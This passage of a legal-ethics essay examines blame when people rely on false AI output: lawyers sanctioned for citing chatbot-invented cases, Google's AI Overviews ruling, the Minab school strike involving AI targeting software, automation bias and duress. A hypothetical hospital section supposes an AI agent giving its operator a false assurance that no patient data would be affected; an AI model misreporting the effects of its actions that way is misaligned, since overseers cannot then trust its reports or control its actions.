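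The judge relied partly on conscious avoidance, a doctrine borrowed from criminal law. It treats a person as knowing a fact if she was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. It does not cover someone who actually believed the opposite, or who was merely "negligent, foolish or mistaken". The judge accepted that poor research alone would have been only unreasonable. But by late April Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese*, knew that Avianca and the court had failed too, and told nobody about his own search. He had also claimed that ChatGPT only supplemented his research, when it was the only source of his arguments.

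LoDuca, by contrast, testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus, and little in the opinion suggests that he suspected it. The judge held that LoDuca had avoided learning the facts by not reading Avianca's brief. The judge also found bad faith because LoDuca had sworn to the truth of documents without any inquiry, though he knew that Schwartz did not practise federal law. This second ground seems stronger, because LoDuca knew that he had not checked the cases, whatever he believed about them. He had also told the court that he was on holiday, when Schwartz was the one away.

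The lawyers compared themselves with a junior lawyer in an earlier case who had signed a complaint containing a client's falsehoods and escaped sanctions. Judge Castel replied that the junior lawyer had no reason to suspect anything. He ordered the two men and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to the judges named on the invented decisions. He also wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's brief or his own orders. Schwartz's conduct in April can't show that he was dishonest when he drafted the argument. But a lawyer's duty under the federal rules lasts as long as he relies on a document, so standing by the cases after the warnings was a separate wrong.

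### Honest lawyers who did not check

Two English cases, heard together in the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), show more clearly that a lawyer can be honest and still be at fault. In one, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and its affiliate. He did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations they put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake cases was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the claim, so it could hardly have deceived her.

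The High Court accepted that neither man had meant to mislead anyone. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires knowing that the material is false or lacking an honest belief that it is true, so the solicitor had not committed it. But his honesty did not excuse his carelessness. The court described a "lamentable failure" to check and referred him to his regulator.

In the other case Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI, but the judges did not find her explanations coherent. They thought she had either included the fakes deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt. They still decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and seemed to be working beyond her competence. They also noted that a case against her alone could not address possible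 failings by the people who had trained and supervised her. Prosecuting only Vasquez after the Tempe crash created a similar problem, since that case did not focus on Uber's decisions.

The High Court also distinguished between the people who worked with Forey. Her instructing solicitor ran an overstretched charity and had trusted a barrister to cite real cases. Nobody suspected him of dishonesty, but after the opposing side warned him in writing, he approved a reply that treated the errors as cosmetic. The court referred him to his regulator. His paralegal had passed on the warnings, asked Forey several times for copies of the cases and followed her supervisor's instructions. The court found her "not at fault in any way".

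Under the judgment, lawyers must check AI legal research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. Forey argued that she lacked access to paid databases, but the court gave this little weight because the National Archives publishes judgments for free.

### Rulings in 2026

Judges have since applied this duty to lawyers who attract more sympathy. In *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), heard in the County Court at Dudley, a solicitor with an unblemished thirty-year career had cited real cases with the wrong references, for points they did not support. A paralegal had used the research tools in the firm's software, and the solicitor had read the results without verifying them, much like the man in Sliwa's example who never read the label on the packet. One passage even referred to "your client", as if it had been written to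 advise a lawyer. The judge found him truthful and remorseful, but called the lapse "inexcusable" in a qualified lawyer because the simplest check would have revealed the errors.

Trusting a specialist product does not seem to help much either. Charlotin lists fines from April 2026 against lawyers whose invented cases came from LexisNexis and CoCounsel, products sold for legal work. Those lawyers had better reason to trust their tools than Schwartz did. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which specialist tools of this kind gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, and looking up a case takes minutes.

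State supreme courts imposed the heaviest penalties on lawyers. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, after a lawyer cited five invented cases, Alabama's highest court ordered $17,200 in doubled costs, restricted the lawyer's future filings and referred the lawyer to the state bar. In *Payne v. State*, Georgia's highest court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and set aside the trial court's order. Charlotin's entry lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as users of AI, so the judge, who was supposed to catch the error, had apparently repeated it.

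English courts have treated prosecutors more leniently. In an extradition case decided in 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two non-existent decisions. The judge accepted its apology and its assurance that it had not tried to mislead him. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* noted that the ruling gave no sign that he had applied the *Ayinde* guidance. In October the High Court considered the conduct of a prosecutor who had relied on an invented case when deciding to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at eleven. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reported that the judges found this "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the result. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reported that the invented case came from an AI answer in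 an ordinary internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have chosen to use AI.

Some lawyers repeat the error even after a warning. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. By then, lawyers will find it hard to claim they didn't know that AI can invent cases.

### The test in practice

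Four questions explain most of the results in these cases, though no court has set out a single test. Did the person honestly believe that the cited cases were real? Was checking easy? Did she have a duty to check? What did she do once someone warned her? Checking was easy in every case below, so the table leaves that question out.

| Person | Honest belief? | Duty to check? | After the warning | Result |
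|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Doubtful by April | Yes | Stood by the cases for ten weeks | Bad faith, joint penalty |
| LoDuca | Probably | Yes | Swore to a second document unchecked | Bad faith, joint penalty |
| Forey | Court did not accept her account | Yes | Gave no coherent explanation | Costs order, referral |
| Forey's instructing solicitor | Yes | Yes, at the latest once warned | Approved a dismissive reply | Referral |
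| Paralegal in *Ayinde* | Yes | Acted under supervision | Asked for copies | No fault |
| Al-Haroun's solicitor | Yes | Yes | Apologised and reported himself | Referral |
| Solicitor in *Rodney* | Yes | Yes | Had a barrister redraft the argument | "Inexcusable" |

Honesty mainly determines how serious the fault is. An honest lawyer who fails to make an easy check is careless, while one who suspects the cases are fake and avoids confirming it is close to a liar. An honest person is at fault only if they had a duty to check, which is why the paralegal escaped criticism. Correcting the error promptly does not undo the original carelessness, but it usually reduces the penalty. Silence after a warning is evidence that the lawyer no longer honestly believed the cases were real.

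### Google and the users who could have checked

In May 2026 a Munich court refused to make users responsible for checking Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That responsibility would at first sight resemble the lawyers' duty. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). German courts had previously held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*), but the Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content. The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will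 appeal.

Schwartz's duty to check ChatGPT's output is consistent with the view that users need not check an AI summary. He presented that output to a judge as law, just as Google presented its system's output to the public as an answer. Neither could escape responsibility by arguing that someone else might have caught the error. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly argues that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies.

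The court also did not have to decide whether a user who acted on a false summary, say by publicly accusing one of the publishers of fraud, would have an excuse. The claimants were the publishers, whom the summaries had defamed, and they could not have protected themselves by checking anything.

A duty to verify makes more sense for a lawyer than for someone reading a search engine's summary. The lawyer knows how to look up a case, has the resources to do it, and is paid to do it. Judges and opponents also rely on her to check, because a court that had to verify every citation would have little time for anything else. The person reading a search summary often lacks this training, and the summary is useful to her mainly because it saves her from reading the sources.

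The American rule in *Mata* also covers people who represent themselves, but it requires only an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". In an English tax case from 2023, which the *Ayinde* judgment summarises, Mrs Harber relied on nine invented decisions that a friend in a solicitor's office had supposedly given her. She did not know that free websites publish judgments, which a lawyer could have used to check the decisions in a few minutes, and she asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine.

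Courts seem to make this allowance in practice. Fifty consecutive entries in Charlotin's database, from 22 April to 6 May 2026, include 28 people representing themselves and 18 private lawyers. The entries record a sum of money against nine of the lawyers but none of the people representing themselves, most of whom received a warning. But some of these proceedings were unfinished, and judges may have spared some people because they could not pay.

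### Whether the machine deceived anyone

People usually reserve "deceive" for someone who means to cause a false belief. Nobody in *Mata* offered evidence that ChatGPT meant to do that. The regulator for solicitors in England explained in 2023 that language models predict the text that should follow an input and have no concept of reality. Schwartz's phrase, "without regard for the truth", describes this better than "lying". A person who spoke to a court that way might be in contempt, since it is enough to lack an honest belief in what one says, but that rule makes sense only for a speaker who can hold such a belief.

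A person who was misled is excused if it was reasonable for her to believe the false statement. The intention behind it makes little difference, since an honest colleague's mistake can be as convincing as a lie. The invented cases in *Mata* were persuasive because they included judges' names, court references and detailed facts, whether or not the AI meant them to be. But Schwartz had asked for cases supporting a conclusion he had already chosen, so he had less reason to trust the result than if he had asked a neutral question.

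The absence of a liar affects how lawyers should check an AI's output. A tax tribunal had suggested asking an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice doubted that this would materially reduce the risk and insisted on checking against an authoritative outside source. Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real was not a useful check, because the same process had produced both the case and the answer. Intention may matter more for how much blame everyone else bears. A human fraudster can take most of the blame, but when the falsehood comes from a system that has not been shown to intend deception, the blame must rest with people and organisations or with nobody.

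### The agent's false assurance

The hospital operator in variant B honestly believed that no live patient data would be affected. If a list on her desk showed which wards each server supports, she would be in much the same position as the solicitor in *Rodney*, because a brief look would have exposed the error, and there is little point in having a person approve the agent's actions unless she looks. If the server's name contained the word "monitoring" and she didn't check the list because she expected that she would then have to refuse, she would be closer to Schwartz.

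If the operator has no list and everything she can see comes from the agent, her position differs from a lawyer's, because a lawyer can check an independent record and she can only ask the agent again. If the hospital has also told her to treat the agent's reports as reliable, and she has seen nothing to contradict them, her belief is reasonable. A criminal court would then probably have nothing to excuse, because she was neither reckless nor negligent.

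If the 60-second limit from variant A also applies, and checking takes a ten-minute call to the ward, the operator cannot verify the statement in time. This alone does not entitle her to act on it. A lawyer who cannot check a case can leave it out or ask for more time, and Schwartz's firm had already obtained an extra month to answer Avianca. Similarly, the operator can refuse to act. Unless she had good reason to fear that delay would do worse harm, the lack of time reduces her blame but does not remove it, because she knew that patients might depend on a statement nobody had checked.

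The approval screen might also require her to confirm that she has checked for patient data. Clicking "yes" without checking would repeat LoDuca's fault, because she would be confirming a check she knew she had not done. But if the hospital demands this confirmation within 60 seconds and the check takes ten minutes, she cannot approve truthfully. The hospital could hardly cite her click afterwards as proof that a person had verified the agent's statement.

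## Mistaken targets: military strikes with AI support

An officer who approves an air strike may depend on a machine's information as completely as the hospital operator in variant B does. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends sites to attack. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

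If the people who approved the strike thought the school was a military building, they made a mistake of fact, which is a false belief about the circumstances that, if true, would have made the act innocent. Criminal law has firm rules for such mistakes, but they developed around individuals who saw something and misjudged it. Information about a modern target passes through databases, software and several people before anyone fires.

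### What is known about Minab

The school stood next to a naval complex of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once been part of the base. Marta Bo, an international lawyer, notes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. Recent satellite images clearly showed painted walls and play areas.

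The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. US officials told Reuters (2026) in March that its inquiry is an administrative investigation, which can lead to disciplinary action. KEYT reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, then held on to it. Asked about the strike, President Trump said in the summer that he had not read the report and "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026).

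In September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had hit the school and that this was a war crime. It saw no evidence that the school was in military use. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the quoted sentence attributes that awareness to a country rather than to a person a court could try.

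What the Americans believed about the building is less certain. Reuters first reported that they had relied on intelligence placing an Iranian commander there. It later withdrew this claim, and its corrected article, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers instead to the school's closeness to the naval complex.

Information about Maven's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials, and their accounts differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. People involved in the Pentagon's review later told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven had included it among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. *Petraeus Says He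 Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises the investigation. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had reduced some work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts, but it did not report that the software ordered the attack.

The two accounts are compatible. The failure to correct an old record was a human error, and the software may have passed it on to people who did not question it. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's summary, which lists reliance on Maven as one contributing cause alongside outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing.

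Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic language model, at the time. According to The New York Times, Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

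### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the plane did not answer radio warnings. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he first regarded the plane as a possible threat.

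Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, attributed the misreadings to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. He thought they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The Defense Department disciplined nobody. The Navy later gave Rogers the Legion of Merit, a high decoration, for commanding the ship during a period that included the shootdown.

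If the reports about Minab are right, the officers at Central Command apparently trusted the machine too readily, whereas the *Vincennes* crew would have avoided their error by trusting theirs. Rogers also has a much better claim to have acted in an emergency, because he thought a fighter was about to attack his ship. At Minab the target was a school building, which anyone could have checked before the war began, and the hurry came from the decision to strike so many places at once.

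### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Criminal law treats mistakes of fact in two ways. The first follows from the definition of the offence, as in Duff's example of the vase. An honest mistake, however foolish, may mean that the person lacked the required intention. A hunter who kills a person he mistook for a deer did not intend to kill a person, so he is not guilty of murder, though he may be guilty of manslaughter if he was careless enough. The second also requires the mistake to be reasonable. Many American states apply this requirement to people who mistakenly kill in self-defence, and American courts-martial apply it to offences that do not require specific intent.

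English law has moved between accepting any honest mistake and requiring a reasonable one. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), a man named Mason had caught a youth who had robbed a woman. Williams saw only the struggle and punched Mason to rescue the youth. The Court of Appeal held that Williams was entitled to be judged on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if his belief was unreasonable. For sexual offences, however, Parliament decided in 2003 that a belief in consent must be reasonable. Parliament thought that someone who can easily find out whether another person consents should have to do so.

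The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, takes the first approach. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. The crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them, so an officer who sincerely took the school for a barracks would not have committed it, even if a glance at a recent photograph would have revealed her mistake. Neither the US nor Iran has joined the court, as Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike*, so the statute matters here mainly as a statement of international standards.

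A tribunal at Nuremberg had been similarly generous in 1948, when it acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge of destroying homes across northern Norway. He had destroyed them because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing his army, and the tribunal judged him by the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

Still, a prosecutor does not have to accept an officer's word about what she believed. Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the people responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. Courts reason similarly about lawyers who say they believed invented cases were real, finding the belief less plausible when it was easy to check. But the inference is weaker for an officer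 with hundreds of targets on a list, because she may never have thought about the one in question.

Rona, who is more willing to assume good faith, thinks the attackers probably did not break the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, but almost certainly broke the duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the outdated intelligence. The duty to take precautions binds every state, but the drafters of the Rome Statute left its breach out of their list of crimes because they considered the standard too vague for criminal punishment.

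American law may be stricter. Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act, by incorporating an article of the 1907 Hague rules, makes it a crime not to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. He therefore has to argue that a school is one of these. Charging an officer with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code would be simpler. Orenstein recommends this in a legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), because a prosecutor would only have to prove that the officer had a duty and culpably neglected it.

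| The officer's state of mind | Crime requiring intent | Crime covering recklessness | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the building is a school | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspects it may be a school and approves without checking | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Never considers the possibility, though a careful officer would | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Checks carefully and is still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

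The UN mission's finding of recklessness corresponds to the second row. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read its statute as excluding recklessness unless a particular crime provides for it. Akshaya Kumar also treats recklessness as the central issue in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026).

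Press reports of the mission's findings name two different crimes. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes a finding that the US launched an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes one that it made a civilian object the target. The first charge fits an attacker who did not care what she hit. The second is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, unless the charge requires only that she aimed at the building. Anzalone writes that the mission rejected the idea of a stray missile and concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the school building, but an attacker can intentionally target a building without knowing that it is a school.

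### Automation bias and the guilty mind

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) examines how this tendency affects criminal responsibility for war crimes. Its main example is an American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British military aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, killing both crew members. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they trusted it, partly because of poor training.

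Coco reviews psychological research in which people helped by a machine did better than people without one when the machine worked, and worse when it failed. Pilots trusted engine-fire detection systems too much even after researchers told them the systems could be wrong. Experts are also prone to this mistake. People are more likely to trust a machine too much if it has been reliable, if it leaves them little to do, or if they have other work at the same time. An approval officer on the first day of a large air campaign would probably meet all three conditions.

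Coco then imagines that the Patriot battery had destroyed a civilian airliner. He warns that if overtrust meant the operators lacked the mental element of a war crime, it would be a further obstacle to accountability. But an operator who noticed the machine's mistake and still let the attack go ahead would have acted intentionally.

The effect of the bias depends on which mental element the crime requires. An operator who believes the label on her screen does not intend to kill civilians, so she has not committed a crime of intent, even if her trust was unreasonable. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and Coco notes that people can be conscious or unconscious of their overtrust. An operator who sees that the aircraft is flying like an airliner, feels a doubt and defers to the machine has knowingly run a risk, but one whose trust keeps her from feeling the doubt has not. This difference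 matters much less under a negligence standard, because a careful operator would have felt the doubt.

Automation bias therefore explains how an honest mistake came about, but it is not a separate excuse, and the ordinary rules determine the mistake's legal effect. Awkwardly, a unit that trains its officers to trust the machine completely also makes it harder to convict them of any offence that requires awareness. Coco ends by recommending legislative, organisational and technical measures to prevent overtrust.

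The people who plan a campaign usually know more about the risk than the people who approve each target. Suppose that 1 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong. An officer who approves one target takes a 1 percent risk, which she may not think about. A commander who orders 1,000 approvals in a day should expect about ten mistakes. He can hardly claim that he was unaware of the risk, though this does not prove that he intends to hit civilians, since every large bombing campaign includes errors. If he has also removed staff who would have caught some of the errors, a charge of recklessness fits him better than it fits the officer.

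### Commanders of machines

Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so he can be convicted without having intended the crime. But the doctrine applies only if someone under his command committed a crime, and perhaps nobody did if the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake.

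Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat the AI system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it. Those people would include military commanders, but could also include operators, procurement officers and developers. They also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that a person who knowingly relies on AI in a way that makes unlawful outcomes more likely can be liable as an accessory. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would convict people without fault, and think judges could adopt both proposals without a new treaty.

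The first proposal rightly focuses on the people who decide how much checking there will be. But calling the system a subordinate does not establish that it committed a crime. A commander can answer for a soldier who massacres prisoners because the soldier has a guilty mind, but nobody has shown that a targeting system has one. Courts would have to pretend that it does or drop the requirement, and dropping it would make the commander liable for an accident that he should have foreseen. Perhaps he should be liable, but then it would be more honest for a legislature to create an offence of negligent targeting. Developers are an even worse fit, since a company may have no control over its software once an army is using it.

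The second proposal depends on how a court measures "more likely". A system might reduce civilian deaths per strike while helping an army carry out ten times as many strikes. A court could then find that the people who rely on the system made unlawful outcomes more likely if it counted total errors, but not if it counted errors per strike.

### Does AI widen the gap?

Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), doubts that machines create a special problem of accountability. Human soldiers often kill civilians by mistake, and international criminal law mostly leaves honest mistakes unpunished, so it is odd to object that nobody goes to prison when a machine misidentifies a target. The record before AI supports him. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military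 disciplined 16 of its members administratively but charged none with a crime, because they had not known they were firing at a hospital.

Bo has put more weight on what automation adds. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), she concentrated on whether the crime covers people who knowingly risk civilian lives, because someone who deploys an unreliable weapon is most likely to be at fault in that way. In her comments on Minab, she says that if AI was involved, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it recommended a target, which could keep them from holding anyone accountable. Rona adds that people have less reason to be careful when they share a decision with a machine and are hard to hold to account for it.

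Heller is right that the law excuses an honest officer whether her false information came from a colleague or a computer. But a rule that was tolerable when errors were occasional may be less so when software lets an army approve targets many times faster. Bo's worry about evidence may or may not prove justified. An officer's thoughts leave no log, but Bo notes that targeting platforms can flag old data and that better logs would help investigators.

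### Justified or only excused?

An officer who makes an honest mistake does not commit a crime that requires intent, so she has nothing to justify or excuse. The distinction between justification and excuse matters if a state charges her with an ordinary offence such as murder or manslaughter. Killing people is normally a crime, but a soldier escapes conviction because the law of war permits her to attack military targets. If she took every reasonable precaution and still attacked something the law protects, on grounds that would have convinced anybody, was the strike permitted, or was it wrong but forgivable?

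On George Fletcher's view in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), mistakenly bombing a school is only excused, not justified. An act is justified if the actual circumstances make it right, and no belief can make it right to bomb a school. Fletcher wants to protect the victims' position. If the strike were justified, then on the usual view nobody would be entitled to resist it, yet a guard who could shoot down the missile would plainly be allowed to.

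Kent Greenawalt argues in *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984) that a reasonable mistake can leave an act justified. People have to act on the information they have. If an officer did what her society would want any officer to do with that information, it seems strange to tell her she did wrong. Greenawalt also doubts that the law can draw a clean line between justification and excuse, or should try to. His view fits the Navy's treatment of Rogers better than Fletcher's does, because organisations do not usually decorate people for a period of service that includes a wrong they have only excused.

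John Gardner agrees with Fletcher but explains the mistake differently. In *Justifications and Reasons* (1996), he argues that an act is justified only if there really is a reason for it and the person acts for that reason. An officer who acts on excellent evidence for a false belief is justified in her belief but not in her act. Her good evidence excuses her because it shows that she met the standard expected of her.

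Mitchell Berman disagrees with the others' approach. *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality* (2003) separates what is morally justified from what the law classifies as justified. A legal justification means that the act was not a crime, while a legal excuse means that it was a crime for which the law will not punish this person. The mistaken officer therefore needs an excuse if the legislature permits soldiers to attack only actual military targets, but she has a justification if it permits them to attack whatever they reasonably believe to be military targets.

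Fletcher's argument from resistance is less persuasive in war than in a street fight. Soldiers on both sides may lawfully attack each other, so a right to resist a strike does not show that the strike was unlawful. But he and Gardner are right about the people killed, whose families have a claim to hear that the attack should not have happened. Calling it "justified" makes that hard to say. Berman explains why courts can still acquit whether they call the attack justified or excused.

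### The people who helped

Whether a defence is called a justification or an excuse is supposed to matter most for the other people involved. Lawyers usually say that a justification extends to those who help, because helping someone do the right thing is also right, while an excuse covers only the person who has it. If a woman may fight off an attacker, a passer-by may hold him down for her. Duress, the plea in the Erdemović war crimes case, is an excuse, so a threat to one soldier gives no defence to another who volunteers.

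The rule that a justification extends to helpers gives absurd results when applied mechanically to a reasonable mistake. Suppose an analyst sees a playground in a new photograph of the target, deletes the photograph and sends the file on. The officer properly checks what remains and approves the strike. If her strike is justified, the analyst is covered too, though he knew about the children. Fletcher avoids this by calling the strike excused. The excuse does not cover the analyst, and a court can treat the officer as his innocent agent, a guiltless person whom another uses to commit an offence.

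Greenawalt can also avoid it by tying the justification to what each person reasonably believed. The officer believed the building was a barracks, but the analyst did not. Once each helper's defence depends on their own information, the choice between justification and excuse matters much less than the textbook rule suggests. A technician who loaded the missile and had no reason to doubt the target has a defence on either view.

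For the deployer, this means an officer's reasonable belief should not protect commanders who had better information. If Central Command's leaders knew their target records were years out of date, the officer's ignorance is no defence for them. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike are more exposed to prosecution than the person who "pushed the button", who would be liable only if she knew her orders were unlawful or if they were manifestly unlawful. Under international law, the state is responsible for its officers' breaches whether or not any of them is to blame.

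The developer's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it built. Bo says targeting platforms let planners choose their data sources and can flag outdated information. If Maven offered such a warning and the military switched it off or ignored it, Palantir has a good answer to criticism. If the screen presented a ten-year-old record as current, the design contributed to the mistake. Buyers also influence designs. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they do not get them. Even a careless design would seldom make the company a criminal accessory, because the Rome Statute generally requires a helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

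Civil claims face a different obstacle, because Congress has barred suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. Relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 sued both the United States and the companies that had built the Aegis system, but a federal appeals court dismissed their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The court thought that holding the manufacturers liable would impose the duty of care that Congress had meant to exclude. It did not need to decide whether the crew's mistake was reasonable or whether the displays had contributed to it. The families received compensation only through a 1996 settlement between the US and Iran, in which the US agreed to pay them $61.8 million.

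## Duress: what counts as a threat

People who plead duress have usually understood the situation and knowingly broken the law because of a threat, unlike Rafaela Vasquez, who was not watching the road, or the lawyers who cited invented cases without checking them. Courts define duress much more narrowly than the everyday idea of having no choice. An operator might still want this defence because she felt she had no choice, for example because the timer was running, she had a target of 40 approvals an hour, or her manager had dismissed the last person who kept refusing.

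### A burglary under orders

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. According to Hasan, her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had a reputation as a violent drug dealer and had talked of three murders he had recently committed. In January 2000, Hasan said, Sullivan and another man ambushed him outside his home. Sullivan ordered him to steal the money from a safe in a client's house and threatened to harm him and his family if he did not. The other man drove Hasan there, gave him a knife and said he had a gun. Hasan forced his way in but could neither open the safe nor remove it.

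The trial judge put four questions to the jury. Did threats of death or serious harm to his family, which he genuinely believed, drive Hasan to act? Would a reasonable person of his age and background have done the same? Could he have avoided the burglary without harm coming to his family? Had he voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to face threats? Hasan would lose the defence if the jury was sure that the answer to any one of these questions went against him. The jury convicted him, and he received nine years in prison.

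The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the judge had not asked whether Hasan foresaw the type of crime he might have to commit. e-lawresources' *R v Hasan* explains that the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored the conviction and held that he could lose the defence without having foreseen this. The Lords' rule was stricter than the trial judge's fourth question, because a person who associates with criminals loses the defence if he ought to have foreseen the risk of violent threats, even if he did not. The reason, according to the CPS's *Defences* (2018), a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, is that the law should discourage people from associating with known criminals.

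Lord Bingham also insisted that the defendant must reasonably expect the threatened harm to follow immediately, or almost immediately, if he refuses. Otherwise he can probably go to the police.

### Knowing and still excused

Keshia Dixon bought several guns at two American gun shows in January 2003, giving a false address and denying that she was under indictment for a felony. At her trial, she admitted knowing that she was committing a crime, but said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters unless she bought the guns for him. She argued that because she had not chosen freely, she could not have had the guilty mind the offences required, so the prosecution had to disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt.

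In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected this argument. Even if the threats had overcome Dixon's will, she still knew that she was lying and breaking the law. Duress may excuse a crime, but it does not normally remove any of the crime's elements. Dixon therefore had to prove that she had more likely than not acted under duress. In England, once a defendant has produced enough evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

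The Court reasoned in part that the party who knows the facts best should have to prove them, and Dixon knew what her boyfriend had said to her in private. This reasoning works less well for a threat on an approval screen, because the hospital keeps the logs and the operator may not have access to them.

The Court also accepted that duress might affect the mental element of some crimes. Recklessness and negligence depend partly on how a reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation, so pressure could help the hospital operator contest the mental element before raising the defence of duress.

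### Killing under threat

Dražen Erdemović was a soldier in a Bosnian Serb sabotage unit. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, he shot about 70 unarmed Muslim civilians at a farm near Pilica. He confessed, but said he would have been killed if he had refused. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to ten years in prison for a crime against humanity, and he appealed.

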